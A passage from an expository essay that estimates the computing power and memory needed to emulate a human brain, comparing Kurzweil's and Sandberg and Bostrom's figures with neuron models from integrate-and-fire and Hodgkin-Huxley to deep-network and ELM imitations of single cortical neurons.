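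The 2012 estimate rests on Kurzweil's theory that the neocortex is a hierarchy of about 300 million pattern recognisers. Some detect simple things, such as the crossbar of a capital A, and others detect abstract qualities such as irony. A total of 10^14 calculations per second allows each recogniser about 330,000. If the neocortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, each recogniser has about 50 neurons and each neuron performs about 6,000 calculations per second, close to the 10,000 from the Texas simulation. Kurzweil says that the mathematics of the neocortex is very similar to an AI technique he had helped to pioneer decades earlier, but a neuroscientist who doubts this has no reason to accept the estimate.

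Repeated modules also came up in a public argument between Kurzweil and the biologist PZ Myers in 2010. Kurzweil had argued that the human genome compresses to only about 50 million bytes, which limits the information the brain's design can contain before experience adds more. Myers replied that the design isn't in the genome in that sense, because a brain develops through complicated interactions among proteins and cells. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* is closer to Myers's view, and adds that the brain's basic systems need sensory input and use to organise themselves.

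This argument has little bearing on computing power, because the length of a program is almost no guide to how much computing it takes to run. A few lines of code can keep a supercomputer busy for a year. Kurzweil pointed out that the cerebellum repeats one module of four neuron types about ten billion times. This makes the cerebellum quicker to describe, but a computer simulating it neuron by neuron would still have to run all ten billion copies. The argument matters more for memory, though Skepticblog objects that each copy has its own meaningful pattern of connections to the rest of the brain, which a simulation would have to store.

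### Copying a particular person

Kurzweil's 2005 memory estimates already allow for this. For functional memory, he starts from the roughly 100,000 "chunks" of knowledge that an expert masters in one field, such as the board positions known to a chess master. He supposes that these are 1% of everything the person knows, which makes 10^7 chunks, and allows a million bits for each. The total is 10^13 bits, or a little over a terabyte. (By 2012 he had cut this to 20 billion bytes, about a sixtieth as much.)

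To model the brain's connections individually, Kurzweil allows 10^4 bits for each of 10^14 connections, enough to record the wiring and the concentrations of signalling chemicals. The total is 10^18 bits, or 125,000 terabytes, which is 100,000 times the functional figure. Per synapse, he allows more than 1,000 times the single byte that Moravec did.

The same chapter gives a separate estimate of the computing speed needed to "upload" a particular person, including that person's knowledge, skills and personality. Kurzweil writes that this may require simulating individual neurons and parts of neurons, such as dendrites and synapses. The calculation reuses the 2001 product and adds a factor:

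10^14 connections × 100 to 200 events per second × 1,000 calculations per event ≈ 10^19 calculations per second.

The extra factor of 1,000 accounts for nonlinear interactions, whose effects don't simply add up, in dendrites and elsewhere in the neuron. In a note, Kurzweil calls this factor a reasonable upper bound and says that most existing simulations use considerably less. The total comes to 10^8 calculations per second for each neuron, 10,000 times as many as the Texas simulation used.

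Kurzweil allowed that copying a person might take 10^19 calculations per second, 1,000 times his lower estimate of 10^16, and he published the two figures together. Dettmers (2015) objects that Kurzweil left out processes inside neurons that add several orders of magnitude, but the higher figure already covers the first three. To refute Kurzweil on emulation, a critic has to show that emulating neurons in detail takes more than 10^19 calculations per second.

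Kurzweil can still fairly be criticized for basing his forecasts on the lower number. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's argument, he estimates that all living human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second, or 10^16 each for the ten billion people he assumes. He also adds to the confusion by often using "emulation" to mean a functional match, as he did in the Computerworld interview. He was more careful in the 2007 talk, where he explained that 10^16 is for "functional emulations" and not for simulating every neuron, which he thought unnecessary.

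Kurzweil calls 10^19 an upper bound, which is reasonable for a functional match but not for emulation. His factor of 1,000 comes from surveying existing models of neurons, which leave out most of the cell's chemistry. If that chemistry matters to how a person thinks or remembers, 10^19 is too low.

This estimate uses the same inflated rate as the 2001 product. Using one event per second instead of 100 or 200 would reduce the total to 10^17, but that correction is unreliable for a model this detailed because a dendrite's voltage keeps changing between spikes. A program that models those changes has to keep calculating them even when no spike arrives. The amount of computing therefore depends mainly on how many pieces the model divides each neuron into and how often it updates them, and much less on how often the neuron fires.

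## How the cost rises with the level of detail simulated

The number of pieces in a model and the number of updates per second are two of the three quantities that set the cost of running it. The third is the amount of arithmetic in each update:

operations per second = number of parts × operations per part per time step × time steps per second.

Kurzweil's 2001 product has this form, with connections as the parts. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom applied the formula to a ladder of eleven levels of detail, adapted from one that the neuroscientist John Fiala had introduced at their Oxford workshop the year before. Levels 1 and 2 represent ideas or whole brain regions instead of neurons, and level 11 tracks quantum interactions between molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom gave no processing figure for those three. The table shows their figures for the rest. (Metabolites are the small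 molecules of a cell's chemistry, and a protein complex is several proteins bound together.)

| Level | What the model tracks | Parts | Operations per part per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s | Storage in terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4 | Spikes of single neurons, state of each synapse | 10^15 | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
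| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in compartments | 10^15 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6 | Also metabolites and signalling chemicals | 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10^19 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| 9 | Also where in the cell the complexes are | 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^9 |
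| 10 | Single molecules | 10^25 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

The inputs for level 4 multiply to 10^19, so the printed 10^18 looks like an error. Zanichelli and colleagues quote the roadmap's range as 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, which covers levels 3 to 9 and excludes the simulation of single molecules. Moravec's 10^14 is below every row, and Kurzweil's 10^16 falls between levels 3 and 4. Kurzweil's 10^19 for copying a particular person equals the corrected figure for level 4.

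In an informal poll at the workshop, participants generally thought that an emulation would need level 4 to 6, which would take 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s by the roadmap's figures. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, although most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5 once people understood the basics. Fiala thought that level 4 was the least detailed level that could capture what is specific to one person's brain, but that capturing the full contribution of ion channels, chemical messengers inside the cell and the randomness of synapses probably requires level 6 or finer. The poll is weak evidence, since Sandberg and Bostrom thank only 13 participants by name, some of them from outside neuroscience, such as Merkle and the economist Robin Hanson. The range the participants favoured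 also spans a factor of ten million in computing power.

### Why each level costs so much more

Finer detail means more parts, since a brain has perhaps 10^15 synapses but 10^25 molecules. Each part also tends to need more arithmetic. A group of neurons simulated with one average activity level needs about one operation per connection per step, whereas a piece of membrane with ion channels has a voltage and several kinds of channel to update, each affecting the others. In the roadmap, the factor for arithmetic per part rises from 1 to 10 to 1,000 and is then assumed, without calculation, to stay at 1,000 for every finer level.

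Smaller parts also change faster, and a time step has to be short compared with the fastest change that the model follows. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that preserving the timing of spikes takes a resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds. Ion channels open in about 0.1 milliseconds, hence the 10,000 steps a second at level 5, and following individual channels and enzymes would take steps 10 to 1,000 times shorter still. The arithmetic adds a further penalty, because charge spreads between short compartments faster than between long ones. With the simplest method of solution, halving the length of every compartment doubles their number and requires steps a quarter as long, so the cost rises eightfold. (Better methods avoid most of this.)

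The short time steps alone rule out simulating a brain at the level of molecules. Simulations of individual atoms typically cover nanoseconds or less, and a few microseconds at best, but an ion channel can take milliseconds to open or close. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. They expect such simulations to help by supplying realistic parameters for coarser models.

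Storage rises much more slowly than processing because it depends on the number of parts and not on how often they change. Between levels 4 and 9, processing rises by a factor of 10^12 and storage by about 10^5. Storage hardly changes between levels 4 and 5.

The jump from level 5 to level 6 is the least convincing in the table. Sandberg and Bostrom assume ten times as many compartments at level 6, without explaining why, and put 100 chemicals in each. They also assume that every chemical needs 1,000 operations per step, as many as an entire compartment at level 5. But concentrations are usually modeled by mass action, in which the rate of a reaction is a constant multiplied by the concentrations of the substances that react. Computing this takes a few multiplications. With 10 operations for each of the 10^18 concentrations and steps of one millisecond, level 6 would need 10^18 × 10 × 10^3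 = 10^22 FLOP/s, no more than the roadmap's figure for level 5. That may be too low, because some reactions in neurons are too fast for steps that long. Others are far slower. Sandberg and Bostrom mention that gene activity changes over minutes to hours and could have a longer step, but in their table they assume it is updated 10,000 times a second.

### From one neuron to a whole brain

It is possible to check these totals by starting from a single neuron. The simplest spiking model, and the usual point neuron, is the leaky integrate-and-fire model:

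C dV/dt = I − g_L (V − E_L)

V is the voltage across the membrane and t is time. C is the membrane's capacitance, the charge needed to change the voltage by one volt. I is the current entering through the synapses. The last term is the leak, in which E_L is the resting voltage and the conductance g_L measures how easily charge escapes. Without input, V drifts back to E_L. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets V.

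A computer solves the equation in small time steps. Once the programmer has combined the constants, each step takes two multiplications, two additions and a comparison with the threshold. With one step per millisecond, that is five operations per simulated millisecond. Eugene Izhikevich gave the same figure in a 2004 comparison of neuron models, which Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 4 to 40, depending on accuracy.

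The leaky model contains no account of how a spike happens. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley supplied one in 1952, from experiments on the giant axon of the squid:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

dm/dt = α_m(V)(1 − m) − β_m(V) m, with equations of the same form for h and n.

C, V, I and the leak term mean the same as before. The two new terms are currents of sodium (Na) and potassium (K). For each, g is the conductance when every channel is open, and E is the voltage at which that current stops. The channels have gates of types m, h and n, and the variables m, h and n are the fractions of each type that are open. A sodium channel conducts only when three m gates and one h gate are all open, so m³h is the fraction of sodium channels that conduct. A potassium channel has four n gates. α and β are the rates at which gates open and close, and they depend on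 the voltage through exponentials. When the voltage rises, the m gates open quickly, and sodium flows in and raises the voltage further. The h gates then close and the n gates open, both more slowly, which brings the voltage back down. These equations produce the spike without a separate threshold rule.

If an exponential counts as ten operations, calculating the six opening and closing rates takes about 83 operations per step. Updating the three gates takes another 18, and calculating the currents and the new voltage takes 18 more, for a total of about 120. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, that comes to 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond, which is Izhikevich's figure. A program that looks up the rates in a stored table instead of calculating exponentials needs fewer operations.

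Izhikevich estimated that his own two-variable model needs 13 operations per millisecond, fewer than Hodgkin-Huxley. He counted 21 biological features that it can reproduce, such as firing in bursts, compared with 19 for Hodgkin-Huxley and 3 for integrate-and-fire. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that such simplifications might reduce the computing an emulation needs by a factor of about 100. In a 2014 study, Michael Skocik and Lyle Long undercut that estimate by examining how short the time steps must be for each model's solution to be accurate. Drawing on both papers, Zanichelli and colleagues put Izhikevich's model at 10 to 40 operations per millisecond when run coarsely, but at hundreds or thousands when run accurately. For Hodgkin-Huxley they give a few hundred to well over a thousand. Requiring accuracy therefore removes most of the advantage of Izhikevich's model, while leaving the Hodgkin-Huxley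 figure roughly unchanged.

These computing requirements are for a neuron with the same voltage throughout. A compartment model divides the cell into compartments, applies the equations to each, and adds a current between neighbours. Modellers usually make the compartments short enough that the voltage differs by only about 5% from one to the next. They can be 100 to 200 micrometres long on a long unbranched fibre, but in heavily branched dendrites the branch points require lengths of 10 micrometres or less. Sandberg and Bostrom use the number of synapses as a rough guide to the number of compartments, which gives 10,000 per neuron, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five may be enough in many situations. The number needed depends on how much the dendrites compute.

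The table multiplies the cost of one compartment by the number of compartments and by the roadmap's 10^11 neurons. It leaves out the synapses.

| Neuron model | Operations per neuron per second | Operations per second for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 × 10^3 | 5 × 10^14 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1.2 × 10^6 | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, five compartments | 6 × 10^6 | 6 × 10^17 |
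| Hodgkin-Huxley, 10,000 compartments | 1.2 × 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^21 |

The bottom row is essentially the roadmap's level 5, but it comes to 10^21, while the roadmap gives 10^22. Sandberg and Bostrom started from about 1,000 operations per millisecond and then multiplied by 10,000 steps a second, as if those operations covered only a tenth of a millisecond. In an appendix, they used almost the same model but forgot to convert milliseconds to seconds, so the printed figure of 1.2 × 10^18 is a thousand times too low. The appendix also gives the model's memory as 1.12 × 10^28 bits, although 10^15 compartments at 14 bytes each come to 1.12 × 10^17. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the 10^28 as the top of the roadmap's storage range. The processing errors are small compared with a range of 15 orders of magnitude, but a critic who cites 10^22 for electrophysiology overstates tenfold what the roadmap's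 own assumptions support.

At the other end, simulating integrate-and-fire neurons takes only 5 × 10^14 operations per second, far less than the roadmap's level 4. The roadmap's figure is higher because it updates every synapse each millisecond. Skipping idle synapses, as the corrected versions of Kurzweil's 2001 calculation do, would cut the level 4 estimate from 10^19 operations per second to 10^16.

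### The two scenarios of 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues used Skocik and Long's method of counting operations to work out two scenarios. Their "simplified lower-bound" scenario has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each spike that reaches a synapse produces a current that rises and then fades along a fixed curve, called an alpha function. Their "moderately complex" scenario has Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments each, which they think is probably enough to capture some computation in the dendrites. Its synapses also change over the short term, following the Tsodyks-Markram model, in which a synapse has a limited stock of resources. Each spike uses up part of the stock, which takes time to recover, so a rapid series of spikes has less and less effect.

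Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate, on the website accompanying *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, that a human-scale simulation would need about 10^19 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). They estimate that a single modern graphics chip could run a worm's or a fruit fly's brain. They judge a human brain to be within the range of the largest AI clusters, such as xAI's Colossus, which had a theoretical peak of over 10^20 16-bit operations per second. However, a cluster would run well below its peak, partly because moving data takes time.

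The group's figures do not all agree. The website gives 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s for a mouse brain, 50 to 100 times the 10^14 in the report. The report allows 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s for each mouse neuron, and Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, allows 1 to 10 million for a simple model neuron. These rates imply between 3 × 10^16 and 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a human brain with 86 billion neurons. The website's figure for a human brain, 10^19 FLOP/s, works out at more than 100 million per neuron, about the same as Kurzweil allowed for copying a person.

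The most likely explanation is the updating of idle synapses. Suppose the brain has 2 × 10^14 synapses and a program performs five operations on each of them every 0.1 milliseconds, the usual step in such simulations. The synapses alone then require 10^19 operations per second. Five-compartment neurons would add only about 5 × 10^17, so the choice of neuron model would barely affect the total. At an average of one spike per second, a program that skips idle synapses makes 10,000 times fewer synaptic updates, and the neurons then account for most of the computing. Zanichelli and colleagues found that such an event-driven program needs several orders of magnitude less computing for every animal they considered, even if it still updates the Hodgkin-Huxley neurons at every step.

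Sandberg and Bostrom had seen little to gain from event-driven programs, but they were comparing them with a different alternative. They gave the cost of an ordinary program, per simulated second, as roughly

c_U N/Δt + c_P F N p

where N is the number of neurons, Δt the time step, F the firing rate and p the number of synapses per neuron. Updating one neuron costs c_U, and delivering one spike to one synapse costs c_P. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, one spike per second and 10,000 synapses per neuron, the program makes 10,000 updates and 10,000 deliveries per neuron per second. A fully event-driven program updates a neuron each time a spike reaches it, which is also 10,000 times a second, so it saves very little. But in this formula synapses already cost nothing between spikes. The large saving in the 2025 figures comes from programs that had been updating every synapse at every step. It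 shrinks when neurons fire often, because keeping track of so many events becomes a burden in itself.

Both scenarios omit neuromodulation (the chemical signals that adjust whole networks), glia, and the lasting synaptic changes that store memories. An emulation built to either specification could not form new long-term memories. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation with no synaptic change at all would be like a severely confused person with amnesia.

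Some of the omitted details would take much more computing to add than others. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a handful of variables per synapse would very likely cover most of the changes that experimenters observe, which might double or triple the computing needed for the synapses. Detailed models of the same process track more than 30 substances and would need far more. Chemicals that spread between cells could add little, because a grid of 10-micrometre cubes through the whole brain has about 1.4 × 10^12 cubes, less than a hundredth of the number of synapses. (The roadmap gives 1.4 × 10^18, another error.) The body and its surroundings would add even less. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated about 10^14 FLOP/s for a body with realistic muscles and several times that for a convincing virtual world, which is negligible beside 10^19, although it is more than Moravec allowed for the brain.

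More compartments would make a larger difference. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that detailed models could need hundreds of them per neuron. With 500 per neuron, simulating the neurons alone would take 5 × 10^19 operations per second. They say that neither scenario is an upper bound.

### What counts as enough detail

An emulation cannot be expected to do exactly what the original brain would have done. Even a network of three neurons can be chaotic, so the smallest difference at the start grows until the model and the original no longer match. Brains are also noisy, and the same person put back in the same state would not behave identically twice. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore ask only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the emulation does is something the original might have done. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the same standard in terms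 of experiments, measuring the noise as the variation between repeated trials on the same animal.

This standard favours coarser models in some places. The spines on which many synapses sit contain so few molecules of some kinds that their chemistry is partly random. A program might reproduce the effects of that chemistry by drawing random numbers with the right statistics instead of following each molecule. But an error smaller than the noise can still matter, because noise largely averages out over time, whereas a simplified equation can be wrong in the same direction every time. A learning rule that strengthened synapses 1% too much would be undetectable in a minute of recorded activity but might alter a person's memories within a year. The necessary level of detail may therefore depend on how long the emulation has to stay accurate.

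A coarse simulation can meet the standard only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that its large-scale behaviour can be predicted without simulating the finer details. A pocket calculator has it, since a model can ignore everything about the transistors except whether each is on or off. Turbulent fluid does not, so predicting its large movements requires simulating the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has scale separation somewhere above the level of atoms, and accept that emulating a whole brain would be infeasible if it had none. They suggest that the separation might occur at the synapse, with a few variables representing its chemistry, or between single molecules and their concentrations. As a reason for caution, they cite a 2008 experiment by Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht in which stimulating a single neuron could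 influence an animal's response to a sensation. The experiment shows that small disturbances sometimes grow into differences in behaviour, but not that the chemistry inside the neuron matters, because a point neuron model also includes the extra spikes.

Existing tests are too coarse to settle which level of detail is enough. One of the most advanced, ZAPBench, gives a model 10 seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and scores its predictions for the next 30 seconds. The recordings sample each neuron about once per second, but integrate-and-fire and Hodgkin-Huxley neurons differ mainly in what happens within milliseconds. Even a model that matched the activity perfectly might have the wrong mechanism, because different combinations of ion channels can produce the same firing.

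Sandberg and Bostrom propose building the most detailed model possible, simplifying it step by step until its behaviour changes noticeably, and using the last level of detail before that change. This requires a detailed model that is already known to be right, and nobody has one for any animal. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend trying to build one for worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies by recording activity, wiring and molecules in the same individuals. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and the best recordings they found captured the activity of about half of them.

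## How much computing a single neuron does

The number of compartments a neuron model needs depends on what the dendrites do. A point neuron is enough if they only carry signals to the cell body. If they also transform those signals, a point neuron is not accurate enough, and an accurate model of one cell might take slightly more computing or far more. Critics of Kurzweil have argued that it takes far more, and some compare a single neuron to an entire artificial neural network.

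### How dendrites compute before the cell fires

Unlike in a point neuron, the effect of a spike in a real neuron depends on where on the cell it arrives. Many synapses have NMDA receptors, channels that open fully only if the signalling chemical is present and the voltage around them is already raised. When several neighbouring synapses are active within a few tens of milliseconds of each other, each raises the voltage for the others, so their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. If enough of them are active, the branch produces its own spike, called an NMDA spike, even if the cell body never reaches its threshold. Ten inputs on one branch can therefore affect the cell much more than the same ten inputs scattered over ten branches.

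*Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review, describes a 2003 model by Poirazi and Mel that treats a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, as a small network with two layers. In symbols,

y = g( Σ_b v_b s( Σ_i w_bi x_bi ) )

Here x_bi is input i on branch b, and w_bi is its weight. The function s is the branch's nonlinear response, v_b is the branch's influence on the cell body, and g is the threshold at the cell body. Meister's equation for the retina has nearly the same form, with bipolar cells in place of branches.

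This model takes only a little more computing than a point neuron. Each synapse is on only one branch, so the inner sums take the same number of additions as before, and the extra work is one nonlinear function per branch. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* (Eyal and colleagues, 2018) proposes estimating how many branches to count by finding the largest number of NMDA spikes that can occur at once without affecting one another. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reports that this number is about 25 in humans and 14 in rats for pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex.

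If each nonlinear function takes 10 operations and the program updates it 1,000 times a second, 25 branches add 2.5 × 10^5 operations per second to each neuron, or 4 × 10^15 for the cortex's 16 billion neurons. Eyal and colleagues regard their count as a lower bound, because many more branches can act separately if their spikes don't have to coincide. Ten times as many branches would add 4 × 10^16 operations per second. But studies of that period matched only a neuron's average firing rate, which is easier than matching the timing of each spike.

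### One neuron that computes XOR

In 2020, Albert Gidon and colleagues reported an unusual kind of dendritic spike in human neurons. According to Shapira and colleagues, Gidon's team recorded from the cell body and the main upper dendrite of the same cell. They found calcium spikes in the dendrite that were largest when the stimulus just reached threshold and shrank as the stimulus grew stronger.

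A dendrite with this response can compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which means responding to either of two inputs but not to both together. One input produces a full-sized spike, while two push the stimulus past the point of greatest response and the spike shrinks. A point neuron cannot compute XOR. Its threshold θ must be above zero for it to stay silent without input, and its weights w_1 and w_2 must each exceed θ for it to respond to each input alone. Then w_1 + w_2 also exceeds θ, so it responds to both together as well. Textbooks therefore used XOR as the standard example of a problem that requires a network.

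Gidon and colleagues recorded the spikes in real cells but demonstrated XOR in a compartment model, so it is still unclear whether brains use this ability. The result is good evidence against treating human cortical neurons as point neurons, but weak evidence that simulating them takes a lot of computing. A network of two or three simple units can compute XOR, and a program could get the same result by replacing the branch function s with one that rises and then falls.

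### A deep network that imitates one neuron

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) asked how large an artificial network has to be to reproduce everything a neuron does with its inputs, rather than one function chosen in advance, such as XOR.

The researchers started from an existing compartment model of a rat's layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron with long, heavily branched dendrites. The model has 639 compartments, and the dendritic compartments include 12 kinds of ion channel. They put one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each compartment, for 1,278 inputs in all, and ran many six-second simulations with random spikes arriving at changing rates. At its heaviest, the input was equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses each receiving one spike a second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses each receiving four. The cell fired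 about once a second on average.

They then trained networks to predict, using only the cell's recent input spikes, whether it would fire in each millisecond and what the voltage at its cell body would be. The most successful type was a temporal convolutional network, which slides learned filters along the record of past inputs and passes the results through several layers.

The score for spikes, called the AUC, is the probability that the network gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen millisecond without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

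| Neuron being imitated | Network | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire point neuron | One hidden unit | 0.997 |
| Layer 5 cell | One hidden layer of 128 units | 0.977 |
| Layer 5 cell | Seven hidden layers of 128 units | 0.991 |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | One hidden layer of 128 units | 0.991 |

The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), puts the necessary depth at five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, a summary from the researchers' own institute, ELSC, converts this to about 600 to 900 artificial point neurons per cortical neuron.

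Most of the network's depth is needed because of the NMDA receptors, since one hidden layer was enough once the researchers removed them. That layer still needed more than one unit, so other mechanisms also make the cell more complex than a point neuron. The researchers separately modelled one branch of a mouse neuron with nine NMDA synapses, and a network with four hidden units was enough to reproduce the branch's effect on the cell body. It also predicted how the response depends on the order in which the synapses are active. A single branch is therefore fairly simple to model, and the difficulty comes from combining many branches.

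The number of layers also depends on how accurate the imitation has to be. One hidden layer already scored 0.977, and a researcher satisfied with that would have reported a depth of one. A score of 0.991 sounds closer to perfect than it is, because the cell is silent in about 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. At the threshold the researchers used to turn the network's outputs into spikes, it wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2% of silent milliseconds, or about two false spikes a second for a cell that fires once a second. Some of these are probably real spikes predicted a millisecond early or late, which matter much less. The study did not test whether billions of these imitations, connected, would behave like a brain.

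### Multiplying by the number of neurons

Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* concludes that if many of the brain's neurons are themselves deep networks, simulating a brain at a biological level will take "staggeringly large computational resources".

The network that imitates a single neuron has about ten million adjustable parameters, according to *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023). If each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, imitating one neuron takes 2 × 10^10 operations per second. Multiplying by 86 billion neurons gives 1.7 × 10^21, but that assumes the cerebellum's tiny granule cells need as much computing as large pyramidal cells. The cortex's 16 billion neurons alone would need 3 × 10^20, which is 30,000 times Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16.

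However, the network takes about as much arithmetic as simulating the cell directly. By the operation counts for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, 639 compartments take about 8 × 10^5 operations per simulated millisecond, and having 12 kinds of channel instead of two might raise that to 5 × 10^6. The network takes 2 × 10^7. Beniaguev and colleagues found that their network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the compartment model, but this is probably because a graphics chip can evaluate a convolutional network for many moments at once. That advantage would mostly disappear in a whole-brain simulation, because each neuron's later inputs depend on what other neurons have just done.

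Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound on the neuron's complexity, because their training might have missed a much smaller network that would do equally well. They tried only two types of network, and they released their data so that others could look for a smaller one.

They also point out that learning in a real neuron changes only the weights at its synapses, which correspond to the network's first layer. The later layers represent fixed properties of the cell, so a cortical neuron is not equivalent to 900 artificial neurons that can each learn something different.

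### Smaller models of the same neuron

Spieler and colleagues used the released data to develop a far smaller model. They suspected that the convolutional network needed so many parameters because its structure poorly matched a neuron's. The network has no memory, so every millisecond it must recompute the cell's state from a long record of inputs. Their Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron stores that state in about 20 numbers, each fading at its own rate. Every millisecond, a network with one hidden layer combines these numbers with the new input to update them.

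The standard version reached the same accuracy with 53,000 parameters. A second version, the Branch-ELM, adds up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite and passes only those sums to the hidden layer. It needed 8,104 parameters, and a trimmed version needed 5,329. An LSTM, an older general-purpose network that also has a memory, needed 266,000.

The table applies the same rule as before, two operations per parameter per millisecond, to each model.

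| Model of the layer 5 cell | Parameters | Reaches an AUC of 0.991? | Operations per neuron per second | Total for 16 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 10,000,000 | Yes | 2 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^20 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | Yes | 5 × 10^8 | 9 × 10^18 |
| ELM | 53,000 | Yes | 1 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^18 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | Yes | 1.6 × 10^7 | 3 × 10^17 |
| Trimmed Branch-ELM | 5,329 | Yes | 1.1 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^17 |
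| Integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | No (0.912) | 2.6 × 10^6 | 4 × 10^16 |

The total falls more than a thousandfold, even though the neuron and the required accuracy stay the same. The ELM also has only one hidden layer, while the convolutional network had seven. "Five to eight layers" therefore describes how hard it is for a network without memory to imitate the cell, not how much computing the cell does.

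Spieler and colleagues fitted the integrate-and-fire model to the same data, and it did much worse than any of the others. This also supports the critics, because a good imitation of this cell needs several internal variables and a nonlinear way of combining branches. The Branch-ELM has both and takes about 16,000 operations per millisecond, about as many as 13 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments need.

These figures could be too low for a real neuron. The data combine about 10,000 synapses into 1,278 inputs, and giving every synapse its own weight could roughly double the arithmetic. The Branch-ELM also depends on knowing which synapses are neighbours, and its accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled their order. Someone emulating a particular brain would need that information for every cell. Like the convolutional network, the ELM imitates a neuron whose synapses never change, so neither model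 includes the computing needed for learning.

The figures could also be too high, because both studies used random input. A neuron in a working brain may receive a much narrower range of patterns. ELSC leaves it to future work to find out which of these capabilities the brain uses.

If Spieler and colleagues' result holds for other cortical neurons, dendrites make Kurzweil's lower figure too low for copying each cell's spikes this accurately, but not his higher one. Divided among the cortex's neurons, 10^16 calculations per second allows each about 600,000, roughly a twenty-fifth of what the Branch-ELM needs, though that could still be enough to do the cortex's job by other means. His 10^19 for copying a person allows each neuron six times what the Branch-ELM needs.

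### Human neurons

The cell in these studies came from a rat, and human neurons may be more complicated. In a 2024 study, Ido Aizenbud and others trained convolutional networks on models of human and rat neurons. Networks of every depth tested predicted the human layer 2 and 3 neuron less accurately than the rat one. Aizenbud and colleagues attribute the difference to the human cell's larger and more complex dendrites and to its NMDA receptors, which respond more steeply to voltage.

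This probably means that copying a human neuron takes more computing, but the study used the same kind of network that overstated the rat cell's requirements a thousandfold. Fitting an ELM to the human model would give a better idea of the difference. The human models are also less certain. Shapira and colleagues mention doubts about whether all human neurons produce NMDA spikes.

*Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) extends the approach to other cell types by training neural operators, networks that learn to turn one continuous signal into another, on detailed models of human inhibitory neurons. For each real neuron, the researchers generated up to 60 compartment models with different ion channel settings, to approximate how the cell's response varies from one trial to the next. If dozens of settings describe one cell acceptably, a simplified model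 does not have to match any one of them exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed the same standard for whole brains, that an emulation's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

### Dettmers's 10^21

The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers compared neurons to convolutional networks before any of these studies. In the 2015 post that criticised Kurzweil, he estimated that the brain performs at least 10^21 operations per second. He argued that Kurzweil had relied on the neuroscience of 2005 and had left out some processes. Dendritic spikes are the main one of these in Dettmers's own calculation.

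He models each neuron in three steps. The neuron filters its recent inputs, applies a nonlinear function, and then fires at random at a rate set by the result. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who later wrote a reply, lays out the multiplication as

8.6 × 10^10 × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 10^21.

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | 8.6 × 10^10 |
| Firings per neuron per second | 200 |
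| Synapses per neuron | 10,000 |
| Recent time steps considered for each synapse | 5 |
| Branches per dendrite | 5 |
| Dendrites per neuron | 50 |
| Recent time steps considered for each branch | 5 |

The first three factors are the ones Kurzweil multiplied in 2001, but with ten times as many connections per neuron, and their product is 1.7 × 10^17. The other four factors multiply that by 6,250. Kurzweil allowed a factor of 1,000 for the same kind of complexity when he estimated the computing needed to copy a person.

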